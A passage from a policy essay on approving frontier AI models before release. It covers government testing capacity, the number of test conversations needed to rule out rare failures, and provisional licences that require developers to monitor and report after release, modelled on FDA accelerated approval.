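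Approval also depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that one plan for compulsory evaluation before release would be effective only if the government's testing centre could keep up with every new model. It adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Gailmard and colleagues put the centre's 2024 budget at $10 million, when Anthropic alone had received $4 billion from Amazon.

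### Approval that depends on later evidence

Much of the dispute treats approval as a single decision based on tests. A regulator that decides this way can learn little about rare failures. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, an auditor would need 30 million test conversations without that failure, even if the judge never missed one. OpenAI's study of replays used about 1.3 million conversations.

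Drug regulators can also approve a product on limited evidence and require the rest later, as the FDA does under accelerated approval. An AI regulator could give a model a temporary licence for a small share of users, on condition that the developer monitors and reports what happens. With 1% of 100 million daily conversations, the developer would have the 30 million conversations it needs in a month. If its monitor caught only 30% of failures, the developer would need 100 days.

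The conditions would have to specify what the developer measures, how well its monitor detects planted failures, and what result would end the licence. Otherwise a developer could report finding no problems without having looked for them thoroughly. The July version of FRONTIER is a partial step toward such conditions. According to the *Washington Examiner*, its verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year.

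This approach suits harms that come one at a time and that a developer can stop by switching the model off. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the first evidence after release could be an attack, so a regulator would have to rely on tests before release. The regulator would also have to rely on those tests if the model's weights were published, because a temporary licence has little effect when nobody can withdraw the model.

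Conditions also work only if someone enforces them. Drug companies often fall behind on the studies they owe the FDA, even though most drugs stay on sale long enough for the studies to be worth finishing. An AI developer could replace its model after a few months and argue that evidence about the old version no longer matters. A regulator could prevent this by refusing to license the new version until the developer delivers the evidence on the old one.
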